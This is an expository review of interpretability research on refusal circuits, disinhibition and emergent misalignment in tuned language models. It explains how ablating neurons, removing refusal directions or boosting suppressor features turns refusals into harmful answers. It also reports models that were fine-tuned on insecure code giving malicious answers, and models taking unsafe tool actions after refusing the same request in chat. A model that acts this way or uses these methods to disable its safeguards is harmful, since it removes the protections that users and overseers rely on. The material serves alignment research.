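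Both descriptions can be right if the amplifiers' activations are negative. For example, if a neuron's output vector has a dot product of −0.2 with refusal words and 0.3 with compliance words, its *c*ₙ is −0.5. An activation of 4 lowers the gap by 2, which favours compliance, while an activation of −4 raises it by 2 by promoting refusal words (0.8) and suppressing compliance words (1.2). The sign of *c*ₙ is therefore not enough to determine which way the neuron pushes or which words it acts on.

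Qwen3-4B has gated MLP layers, so roughly half of its activations could be negative. The symmetry that undermined the four neuron groups in the toxicity study applies here too, so labeling a neuron a gatekeeper or an amplifier is arbitrary. A split of 22 to 28 is also well within what 50 coin tosses would produce.

The neurons probably form a single group that supports refusal. Liu and colleagues list the importance of the top 20, and it is negative for every gatekeeper and amplifier, which means they all favoured refusal more when the model recognised the harm than when it didn't. They note that the split into two groups reappeared when they repeated the search with half of the prompts. But *c*ₙ depends only on the weights, so any neuron found in both searches must have the same label. The researchers also ablated each group separately, and report that ablating both together reduced the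 refusal gap by an amount within 12.6% of the sum of the two separate effects. That sum doesn't show how much each group contributed. If the amplifiers pushed towards compliance, removing them alone should have made the gap larger.

### Behaviours that tuning works against

Liu and colleagues applied their method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Ablating the top 50 neurons reduced the gap by 64% for refusal and by 80% for sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false claim. It had no effect on the other six: choice of language, factual recall, step-by-step reasoning, arithmetic, tool use and writing code. They conclude that "opposition circuits" arise only where tuning works against a tendency from pretraining, and only if most of the opposition comes from MLP neurons.

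If two of the eight behaviours involve opposition, an unrelated effect would have a 1 in 28 chance of picking out the same two. But the researchers themselves decided which behaviours tuning opposes, and the paper is inconsistent about one of them. A table lists tool use in Qwen as one that tuning does not oppose, while the text describes tuning as opposing it through attention.

Refusal may not be an example of counterbalancing at all. In a comparison of Qwen2.5-7B before and after tuning, the refusal gap on harmful prompts was already about 4 in the pretrained model, and tuning raised it to about 16. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing tendency rather than opposed one, although the gap may be a poor measure for a model that has never learned to hold a conversation, since "I" can begin almost anything. Ablating 50 neurons in the tuned model reduced the gap by 57%, to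 about 7. This would undo roughly three-quarters of what tuning had added and still leave the model favouring refusal.

The same comparison suggests how tuning produced the change. The largest weight differences were all in the attention layers, and none were in the 50 neurons. Tuning seems to have connected existing neurons to new inputs, which is closer to redirection than to opposition. Herring and colleagues found that the neurons that best distinguish harmful from harmless prompts are mostly different before and after tuning, with an overlap of 8.5% in a small Llama model and 14% in a small Qwen model. The two findings are compatible, because a neuron can keep its weights and still start responding to harm if the attention layers change its input.

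The results on sycophancy don't fit a simple opposing force either. When Liu and colleagues ablated ten neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller model, the share of false claims it corrected fell from 52% to zero, as expected if the neurons pull against agreement. But a similar ablation also stopped the model from abandoning its own correct answers when a user challenged them, which it had done for 37% of questions. Removing a pull against agreement should have made it give in more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons make the model doubt whatever statement came last, whether the user's or its own.

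The ablated model only partly lost its tendency to correct false claims. When told that the capital of France is London, it began by agreeing, but then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. As with refusal, the ablation changed how the answer began but left the underlying knowledge intact.

SmolLM3-3B provides a better example of release. Ablating the neurons associated with code unexpectedly made the model write more code. Liu and colleagues infer that tuning had added a suppressor of a habit from pretraining. The ablation brought back the behaviour itself, not just a different way of avoiding it. But the behaviour was a harmless formatting habit, and the finding rests on one small model.

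### Differences between model families

Ablating 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B in this comparison, by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B or Gemma 4. Liu and colleagues explain much of this variation by the ratio of what the last layer adds to the refusal score to what has already built up in the residual stream. Across 13 models, this ratio accounted for 81% of the variation in how much ablation reduced the gap. But it is only a rough guide to individual models, since Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B had the same 39% reduction with ratios of 0.62 and 0.20, respectively.

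A model may have components whose removal weakens refusal even if one method fails to find them. Khindkar and Povarova cut refusals to 55% in Gemma-2-9B by ablating SAE features. In Llama-3.2-3B, neurons chosen by a different method reduced the gap by 49%, against 34% for those chosen by Liu and colleagues' method in the same comparison. Some of the apparent differences between model families therefore come from how well the search method works on each family.

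The effect of removing a whole direction also varies between models. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in a range of chat models depended on a single direction in the residual stream. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, only partly reproduced this in five models. Removing the direction reduced refusals in Command-R and, to a lesser extent, in Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check for side effects on harmless prompts, so a poor choice of direction may explain some of the failures. In GPT-OSS-20B, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that removing the best single direction coherently reversed just 4% of refusals. Another direction removed 88%, but only by making the answers incoherent.

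One model may also have several refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes features shared by many categories of refusal from features specific to one category. According to Khindkar and Povarova's summary of that work, directions for eleven categories produced refusals about equally well and differed mainly in how the model refused. A release test that removes one direction could miss most of the others.

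In their main experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave five models harmful requests in ordinary chat, then matching requests with tools available, such as one for placing a trade or retrieving a patient's record. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests in chat. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe use of a tool when tools were available. In four of the five models, activity along the refusal direction was lower when tools were present.

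We would expect this dependence on context from fear extinction, and it shows that refusal in one format does not guarantee restraint in another. But a weaker pull toward refusal explains only part of the result. Restoring the refusal direction to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe actions, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. Redirection predicts the same pattern if tuning has connected harmful requests to a verbal refusal but not to a decision not to act.

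### The same base model, tuned in three ways

Model families differ in architecture, pretraining and tuning, so comparing them can't show which of these shapes refusal. To separate these factors, Nguyen and colleagues tuned each of three pretrained models in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the second added written reasoning about whether a request was safe. The third was ORPO, which like DPO learns from preferred and rejected answers. All three methods drew their safety examples from the same source, but ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other two used 20,000.

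They then replaced each component's activity on a harmful prompt with its activity on a harmless one, and measured how far the refusal gap moved towards its value for the harmless prompt. An effect of 1 means the gap moved all the way, so the component was essential to the refusal. A negative effect means the gap moved the other way, so the component had been weakening the refusal. The table gives the most prominent effects and, in brackets, the share of adversarial harmful prompts that got past each model.

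| | Fine-tuning on answers | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head works against refusal, −0.33 (48%) | The last MLP layer supports refusal, 0.90 (45%) | Smaller effects spread over MLP layers (22%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | All components support refusal to a similar degree, 0.24 to 0.47 (44%) | One late MLP layer works against refusal, −0.44, and another supports it, 0.25 (39%) | All components support refusal to a similar degree, 0.24 to 0.47 (3%) |
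| Qwen3-8B | Late MLP layers support refusal (35%) | One late MLP layer works against refusal, −0.36 (37%) | Late MLP layers support refusal, up to 0.48 (19%) |

The refusal mechanism depends on the tuning method, even with the same starting model. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from fine-tuning with reasoning. The mechanism also depends on the model, since ORPO produced a diffuse mechanism in Llama and one with strong individual layers in Qwen. An ablation study on one chat model therefore can't establish how tuning suppresses behaviour in general.

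When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma was fairly unstable, with average correlations of 0.45 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 for ORPO. They also patched individual components only in the five layers with the largest effects, so they may have missed important components in other layers. Similar mechanisms need not be equally effective. Gemma's components looked alike after ordinary fine-tuning and after ORPO, yet adversarial prompts succeeded 44% of the time in one case and 3% in the other.

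The components that work against refusal matter most to the push-pull hypothesis, because they suggest that a tuned model can contain a push towards compliance while it refuses. The attention head in Llama had an effect of −0.33 after ordinary fine-tuning, −0.20 after fine-tuning with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO, and the share of adversarial prompts that succeeded fell in the same order. This could be a coincidence, since there were only three versions of one model. But if the head carries a tendency from pretraining, that tendency was weakest after ORPO, the most effective of the three methods. If tuning had counterbalanced the tendency instead, the head would have kept its full strength and a larger pull would have developed against it. Measuring the same head in the pretrained model would show whether tuning weakened an existing push or created a new one.

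## Features that silence other features

The refusal experiments mostly measured how components raise or lower the scores of particular words, but components also affect one another. If one feature keeps a second inactive, the second contributes nothing to the answer until something weakens the first. A chain of such effects can produce disinhibition, as in the cortex, and researchers have traced a few of these chains in tuned language models.

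### Negative edges

Most of this work uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations at one point. Each feature has an input vector **e** and an output vector **d**. When the dot product of **e** with the residual stream passes a threshold, the feature becomes active and adds a multiple of **d** to the stream.

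The edge from feature A to a later feature B is the dot product of A's output vector with B's input vector:

*w* = **d**ᴬ · **e**ᴮ

Suppose A's output vector is (0.6, −0.8) and B's input vector is (0.5, 1). The edge from A to B is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so if A has an activation of 6, it lowers B's input by 3. If the rest of the stream gives B an input of 5, and B needs 3 to become active, A lowers the input to 2 and B stays silent. Halving A's activation raises B's input to 3.5, and B becomes active. B may itself have a negative edge to a third feature, C. By silencing B, A allows C to become active without itself adding to C's input.

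Transcoder features never have negative activations, so the sign of an edge has a definite meaning. This avoids a problem with gated MLP neurons, whose labels as "toxic" or "anti-toxic" were partly arbitrary.

Negative edges also make bypass and opposition harder to tell apart. If B is a harmful feature and tuning strengthened A, B is inactive, which looks like bypass. But B's input combines a push of 5 and a pull of 3. Weakening A would bring B back, so the model could pass a release test even though the harmful feature had been silent.

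### Why a silenced feature is easy to miss

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, report that roughly 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive on any one prompt. Most are inactive because nothing drives them. Others may receive strong positive input, but active features hold them below their threshold. The recorded activation is zero in both cases, so a probe trained on activations learns nothing from these features, and a map of how active features influence one another omits them. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to add up the positive and negative contributions to a feature's input separately.

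Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, faced the same problem in vision models. A feature for bananas should not respond to a duck's yellow bill, and inhibition may prevent this. Finding the images that inhibit the feature most doesn't help much, because the network discards negative values, however far below zero they fall. The researchers instead looked for images that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time.

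Negative weights into a feature may only correct for the slight overlap between unrelated features in a crowded network. This correction also produces a mixture of large positive and negative inputs, so that mixture doesn't necessarily show that the network is suppressing the feature for any other reason.

### "Can't answer" as a default

The clearest disinhibition circuit is in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which researchers at Anthropic studied in 2025. When they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it did not recognise the name and apologised that it could find no record of him. When they had the same model continue a text about Batkin instead, it guessed pickleball.

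In a chat, features that respond to the conversation format activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which are active by default whenever a name appears, also activate this group. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both groups, so the model answers "basketball" instead of declining.

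The researchers tested this account by turning features up and down.

| Question about | Usual answer | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | An apology | Activate the known-answer features | The model names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Inhibit the known-answer features | The model sometimes expresses uncertainty |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate the unfamiliar-name features | The model still doesn't decline |
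| A paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Inhibit the known-answer features | The model eventually declines |

The last case suggests how some false answers arise. Karpathy's name is familiar enough to silence the default, even though the model can't name one of his papers.

The most interesting finding for the push-pull hypothesis is that features related to sport stay active while the model apologises in the Batkin case, and still push towards naming a sport. The model apologises because a parallel pathway promotes the apology more strongly, which is redirection. The surviving push towards a sport presumably produced the random one that appears after the intervention.

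However, this was not a clean release test, because the researchers silenced the default by adding activity to the known-answer features, which might also promote an answer directly. They needed activations far above natural levels, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline in the Jordan case, which also suggests that part of the mechanism is missing from their account.

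Tuning may also have built this circuit from features the model already had. Another group trained SAEs on a pretrained model and found directions for known and unknown entities. The same directions controlled whether the chat version declined to answer, so tuning seems to have put an existing distinction to a new use.

### A default "No" that tuning strengthened

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar circuit in Gemma3-27B. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as bread to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. By default, "gate" features promote the answer "No". An injection activates a great many "evidence carrier" features, which have negative edges to the gates. When the researchers removed the evidence carriers' response to an injection, the main gate's activity roughly doubled.

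The "Yes" seems to come from releasing the gates rather than from a stronger push by the features that promote it. Resetting the top 200 gates to their no-injection level cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Doing the same to the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference.

In something close to a release test, the researchers also copied the gates' activations from runs with an injection into runs without one. The tuned model then falsely claimed to detect a thought up to 25% of the time. It never did this with its gates left alone, whereas the pretrained model had done it 42% of the time. Turning down the gates therefore brought back a good part of this earlier tendency. The rates are not strictly comparable, though, because the two models received differently formatted prompts.

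Here tuning does appear to have created much of the opposition. The main gate's response, high without an injection and low with a strong one, was much weaker in the pretrained model. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public snapshots from each training stage, the model learned to tell whether an injection was present during DPO, not during supervised fine-tuning. In a smaller training run, DPO produced a gap of 14 percentage points between the rates of true and false detections, compared with 0.6 when the researchers shuffled the training preferences. The toxicity studies lacked this kind of control, although this one tested the model's answers and not the gates.

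Removing the refusal direction also increased reports. With a weaker injection, it raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false claims only from 0% to 7.3%. As in the brain, removing inhibition had the most effect where something was already driving the response. This shows that preference training can create a tendency that other features then switch off, although none of these results concern harmful behaviour.

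### When the safety features lose their activity

Swain and Dutta looked for the same arrangement in refusal. If other features silence a feature that supports refusal, the model can give a harmful answer without any increase in the push towards it. This is disinhibition in the strict sense, because the pull against the answer has itself been inhibited.

They scored each feature by multiplying three quantities:

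score = drive × suppression × criticality

Drive is the dot product of the feature's input vector with the residual stream. Suppression is the sum of the negative edges from active features, each multiplied by its source feature's activity. Swain and Dutta express both as standard deviations from the average for the safety features they tested. Criticality is the share of refusals that turn into harmful answers when they set the feature to zero. The top feature in Qwen3-8B had a drive of 1.42, a suppression of 1.20 and a criticality of 0.499, for a score of 0.85.

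The study covered five models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each, a filter selected 50 features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. Depending on the model, zeroing a single feature changed at least one refusal into a harmful answer for 78% to 100% of the selected features. One harmful answer in up to 100 attempts is weak evidence, given that the AI judges disagreed with one another on 3.5% to 6.4% of such labels. But zeroing some features produced harmful answers at much higher rates, up to 82.5%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the 3 harmful answers in 520 that Liu and colleagues obtained by zeroing 50 neurons, although the models and components were different.

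Swain and Dutta then compared cases in which a model refused a request with cases in which it failed to refuse the same underlying request. Among the top-scoring features, suppression typically rose two- to fourfold and activity fell by up to 80%. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B, where one feature's activity dropped from 59.6 to 11.9 as its suppression quadrupled. Across the three tuned models, activity fell in 20 of the 30 features listed, and suppression rose in 19 of those 20. Suppression rose in only two of the ten features that became more active.

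To test whether suppression was the cause, they left the request alone and multiplied the activity of a feature's suppressors.

| Change to the running model | Average change in the safety feature's activity | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors doubled | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors multiplied by 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors multiplied by 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features in the same layers multiplied by 8 | −6% | 5% |

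The comparison with random features makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But the decline is much smaller than simple subtraction predicts. If doubling the suppressors removes 24% of a feature's activity, multiplying them by four should remove three times as much, or 72%. Rescaling the stream between layers may limit the effect, or a few features may turn off immediately while others barely respond. The experiment also amplifies the suppressors' own effects on the answer.

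The score also has problems. The residual stream already contains what suppressors in earlier layers added, so the "drive" is closer to push minus pull than to the push alone. A feature with a push of 10 and a pull of 9 would seem to have a drive of 1. Because the score is a product, two below-average values also make it positive. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, the features that lost the most activity had below-average drive and below-average suppression during ordinary refusals. The four highest-scoring features in that model do not appear in the comparison.

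It is also unclear whether all of these features are pulls. In Gemma-2-2B, the candidates' output vectors pointed very slightly towards refusal on average. In Qwen3-8B, the higher a feature scored, the more its output vector pointed away from refusal. This direct contribution is the opposite of what a simple push-pull account predicts. Zeroing these features still made the model less likely to refuse, so they may act through later features.

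When refusal had failed in Gemma-2-2B, returning a single safety feature to its earlier activity restored the refusal in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). Turning down a feature's suppressors made the feature more active but did not reliably restore refusal either. Swain and Dutta infer that refusal needs several of these features at once, so it can fail when one is lost and restoring just one is not enough while the others remain suppressed.

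### Secondary directions around refusal

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* that broad directions can also promote or suppress one another. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B, already tuned for chat, to refuse harmful requests, then analysed how its activity had shifted. One main direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Several secondary directions responded more to how a request was framed than to its subject.

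Pan and colleagues measured how much four directions in layer 14 contributed to the main direction in layer 25. The largest direction in layer 14 had a relevance of 0.517. Two secondary directions weakly supported refusal, with relevances of 0.094 and 0.086, and a third opposed it, with a relevance of −0.108.

Removing most of the secondary directions made the model refuse less, so they have a causal role in refusal. But on harmful requests, the model's activity along the main direction moved further from its usual values for harmless requests. A single scale from compliance to refusal can't account for this, because on such a scale less refusal would bring the activity closer to those values.

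### Opposition that predates tuning

All these circuits come from models that learned to predict text before being tuned for chat, and pretraining alone produces opposing components. The best-understood example is in GPT-2 Small, which had no alignment tuning. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of its attention heads in *Copy Suppression*.

Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimated that this mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. The mechanism makes the model's predictions more accurate by reducing overconfident copying.

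The same mechanism accounts for the "negative name mover" heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found. When the model has to continue "John and Mary went to the store, and Mary gave a bottle of milk to", some heads promote the correct next word, "John", while the negative heads make it less likely.

Copy suppression comes closer to detailed balance than anything DPO has produced so far. The more confidently the earlier layers predict a repeated word, the more the attention head attends to it, so the pull on that word grows with the push. A transformer can evidently learn a matched pull without loops or special inhibitory cells, and it learned this one because the pull improved its predictions.

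Large opposing contributions may be normal in language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites Oskin's study of 18 models, in which the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those in its favour. The model can still predict that token because only its score relative to other tokens matters. Large opposing contributions found in a tuned model were therefore probably there before tuning.

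To attribute opposition to tuning, researchers need to measure the same components in the pretrained model. This comparison supports the attribution fairly well for the gates in Gemma3-27B. It does not support it for the suppressed safety features, because two of Swain and Dutta's five models had only been pretrained. In one of these, Gemma-2-2B, suppression of all ten features they examined rose by 3.2 to 6.6 times when refusal failed, although only three clearly lost activity. Features that suppress refusal can evidently exist without chat tuning.

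### What edges and ablations leave out

A transcoder imitates the model, and its errors can hide the features researchers are looking for. Its features also may not be separate parts of the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of them are "neurons in disguise". In one example from Gemma 3 4B, features for the word "red" combined several neurons that each responded to other things as well. An edge between two features may therefore summarise many connections, some of which have opposing effects.

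Edges computed from output and input vectors also miss inhibition that works through attention. In the circuit for names, *Interpretability in the Wild* identified "S-inhibition" heads, which steer other heads away from the repeated name, Mary, and towards John. These heads change which information moves between tokens, so the dot product of two MLP features would not reveal them.

A different weakness of ablation is that other components can make up for part of the loss, as in the refusal experiments. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found it between attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in several models on ordinary text, but the compensation was incomplete and varied a lot between attention heads. Some of it may not involve backup components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that earlier work traced part of the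 effect to the rescaling of the residual stream, which gives the remaining contributions more weight when one is removed.

Suppression can also produce self-repair. Suppose one head adds 5 to a word's score and a later head, responding to the first, subtracts 3, for a net contribution of 2. Ablating the first head leaves the second with nothing to suppress, so the net contribution falls to 0. The score drops by 2 rather than 5, as if the model had repaired the other 3. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of self-repair in the name task to this mechanism.

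A harmful feature under a well-matched pull would mislead researchers in the same way. Ablating it would hardly change the answer, so they might conclude that it was inactive or unimportant. Ablating the pull would reveal the push, unless a second suppressor responds to the rising score and partly replaces the pull. Measuring how the remaining suppressors change during a release test would show how much of the push they offset.

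## Which features move when harmful fine-tuning undoes alignment

Further training on harmful examples can make an aligned model misbehave again. If the original tuning countered a harmful push with an opposing pull, weakening that pull would be enough to bring the behaviour back. The harmful training could also strengthen the push, or do both. The model's answers look the same in all three cases, so researchers compare its features before and after the harmful training, then steer with individual features to find out which changes cause the misbehaviour.

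### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 answers to ordinary programming requests. The code in the answers had undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and called for the end of humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or financial advice can cause it too.

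Most studies measure misalignment with the same eight open-ended questions. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites misalignment rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model trained on the same code.

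Betley and colleagues found that training on the same insecure code didn't cause this damage when the requests explained that the flaws were there for teaching, so the code can't be the whole cause. The model seems to pick up the character of someone who would add the flaws without saying so.

Later in 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that character inside GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with about 2 million features on a middle layer of the base model (the pretrained model, before any chat tuning), then picked out the features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. Several represented morally bad characters, which they called misaligned personas. Adding one of these features to an aligned model made it misbehave, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made it behave better. This is good evidence that harmful training adds a push toward misbehavior through features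 that already existed. The study did not establish whether the pull against misbehavior also weakened, because it focused on features whose activity had risen.

### The features that fell

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, studies the other end of the list, the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after bad-advice training. OpenAI added these features to the misaligned models one at a time, at every token, using a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical residual stream vector.

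Several of these features made the models behave well again. Of the ten that worked best, seven relate to answering questions, explaining or giving advice. One is active at the start of an answer in question-and-answer text, another on planning and risk assessment, and another on supportive tips from people who have had the same problem. The other three are active on sad news, quotations in official announcements, and legal or financial paperwork, which are less obviously connected to good behaviour.

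The feature whose activation had fallen the most was also the best at repairing the models. Restoring it brought misaligned and incoherent answers each below 1% in every misaligned model, while all the other repairing features made the models less coherent. On web pages, it is most active on instructions and explanations for consumers. In a chat, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other feature in the SAE. OpenAI named it the "assistant persona" feature.

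Many of the features that were best at repairing misaligned models had only a limited ability to make the original, well-behaved model misbehave when subtracted from it. The misaligned persona features could both repair misaligned models and make the original model misbehave. OpenAI concluded that the persona features actively cause misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

### Repair without release

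This asymmetry counts against the strong form of the push-pull hypothesis. Subtracting a protective feature from a well-behaved model roughly tests whether the feature was suppressing an active push towards malice. If it was, the malice should have appeared.

Strengthening a feature can make a model less malicious even if that feature wasn't suppressing malicious answers in the original model. Suppose a model can answer a question helpfully, whimsically or maliciously, with scores of 8, 4 and 0. It is helpful 98% of the time. Bad-advice training changes the scores to 4, 4 and 5, so 58% of answers are malicious. Strengthening a feature that adds 6 to the helpful score cuts that to 0.7%. But subtracting 6 from the helpful score in the original model leaves scores of 2, 4 and 0, which make it whimsical 87% of the time and malicious less than 2%.

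Under opposition, the original malicious score of 0 would be a push of 10 minus a pull of 10. Removing the pull would raise the score to 10 and make 88% of the answers malicious. OpenAI's result looks more like redirection. When the researchers subtracted the assistant persona feature, another model described the resulting answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". The feature seems to promote a good answer rather than cancel a bad one.

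The vector probably doesn't point directly away from malice either. If it did, subtracting it would steer the model towards malice, which could make the model misbehave even if alignment tuning hadn't been counterbalancing a harmful push.

Redundancy is one of a few ways the strong form could still be true despite this result. Suppose ten protective features each contribute a pull of 1.2 against a push of 10, and the behaviour appears when the net score passes 1. Removing one feature leaves a net score of −0.8, so the behaviour doesn't appear. Harmful training that weakens all ten by 30% raises the score to 1.6, and the behaviour appears. Strengthening just one of them by 4 then lowers the score to −2.4. So a single feature could repair the model even though removing it from the original model would not produce the behaviour. OpenAI steered with one feature at a time. Subtracting many of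 them together from the original model would test this explanation. Swain and Dutta's work on refusal gives it some support, since refusal also seemed to depend on several features at once.

The choice of questions could also explain the asymmetry. An open-ended question may not activate malice at all, so there would be nothing to release. A model could still have a strong pull against harmful answers that matters only when someone asks for one. If so, the asymmetry shows that good behaviour on innocent questions doesn't depend on holding back a harmful push, but not whether the same is true for harmful requests.

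Selection may also exaggerate the asymmetry. These features are the ones that did best at repairing models, so their repair scores reflect luck as well as real effects. Selection doesn't inflate their scores for causing misalignment in the same way.

Finally, the search may have missed the real pull. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features whose activity changes most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They instead estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

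attribution ≈ −(**g** · **d**) × ((**a** − **ā**) · **d**)

Here **d** is the feature's vector, **a** is the model's activity, and **ā** is the average activity over many prompts. The gradient **g** measures how quickly the answer becomes less likely as the activity changes. If **g** · **d** is −0.5 and the activity along **d** is 4 above average, the attribution is 2. A feature gets a high attribution only if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely.

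One test, on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, used 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. It compared the 100 features that most favoured the misaligned answers with the 100 whose activity had risen most. The first group included more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment. The strongest, a feature for provocative and extreme language, increased misalignment by 53% when added to an aligned model.

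These features are all candidates for a push. The bottom of the same ranking should hold the features that most favoured the aligned answers, which would be better candidates for a pull than features whose activity only fell. Computing attributions in the original model would show whether harmful features are active and pushing while the model behaves well.

### Back to the base model, or towards a persona?

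*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, July 2025) proposes an explanation of emergent misalignment that doesn't involve personas. It argues that training on insecure code erodes the earlier alignment tuning, so the base model's behaviour returns. This is the simplest form of the lost-pull explanation.

Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version (the instruct model), and the instruct model after further training on insecure code (the misaligned model). The base and misaligned models gave similar probabilities to an answer about wanting to kill dangerous people, while the instruct model gave it a much lower one. Giordani then ran all three on the insecure code and recorded their internal activity over the first 64 tokens of each answer. For each layer, Giordani subtracted the base model's average activity from the instruct model's to get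 an "alignment direction". The misaligned model's position along this direction matched the instruct model's in the early layers but moved back towards the base model's in deeper layers.

The comparison had no model trained on secure code, so the drift might come from training on any code. Giordani found that insecure code requested for an educational reason often pushed the instruct model's weights in a direction unrelated or partly opposed to that of the same code requested without one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the calculation first subtracted an average from the gradients. If that average covers both sets, some opposition is inevitable. For example, two equal-sized groups with averages of 5 and 3 have an overall average of 4, and subtracting it turns them into +1 and −1.

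Drake and Eberstadt supplied the missing control in July 2026. They trained the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model, on either insecure or secure code, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, a LoRA of rank 32 trains about 328,000 weights instead of about 26 million.

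They then measured how the models' internal activity had changed along two axes. The alignment axis runs from the base model's average activity to the instruct model's, much like Giordani's direction. The persona axis runs from the average activity on aligned answers to the average on misaligned ones. The two axes are almost at right angles. The table gives the cosine between each axis and the change that training produced, so a negative cosine with the alignment axis means the model moved back towards the base model.

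| Training of the instruct model | Alignment axis | Persona axis | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | +0.11 | 3.4% |
| LoRA, secure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | about 0 | about 0.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.07 | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.07 | about 0.2% |

All four versions drifted back towards the base model in the same way, but only one misbehaved, and only that one moved towards the persona. The same thing happened when Drake and Eberstadt started from the base model, where LoRA on insecure code gave a cosine of +0.15 on the persona axis and 1.8% misaligned answers. So in this model family, drifting back towards the base model is not enough to cause emergent misalignment.

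Movement along the persona axis was the one difference that went with bad behaviour, but it was a small part of the total change. About 1% of the squared length of the change lies along the persona axis (cosine 0.11), compared with about 60% along the alignment axis (cosine −0.78). A study that measured only the alignment axis would have found erosion in every model and missed this difference.

This evidence is partly circular because Drake and Eberstadt derived the persona axis from misaligned LoRA models, including the ones in question. But the movement appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, and interventions show that the direction affects behaviour. Adding it to a different model that shared only the pretraining produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with 1.1% for random directions. In a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the model's own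 persona direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction resulted in about 22%.

Misaligned models don't closely resemble pretrained models in their answers either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 320 questions about harmful subjects. All seven misaligned models had significantly different scores from the pretrained model, and the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. If harmful training simply uncovered the pretrained model, both should do badly on the same questions. The pretrained model does have some influence on the answers, but so does the harmful training data.

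### Why LoRA and full fine-tuning differ

Drake and Eberstadt think LoRA moved towards the persona because it has too little capacity to learn insecure code except by strengthening an existing persona that would write it. They think full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build a dedicated skill, so it doesn't need the persona. The effect of LoRA's rank fits this explanation. In a separate set of runs, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and the cosine with the persona axis fell from +0.17 to +0.05.

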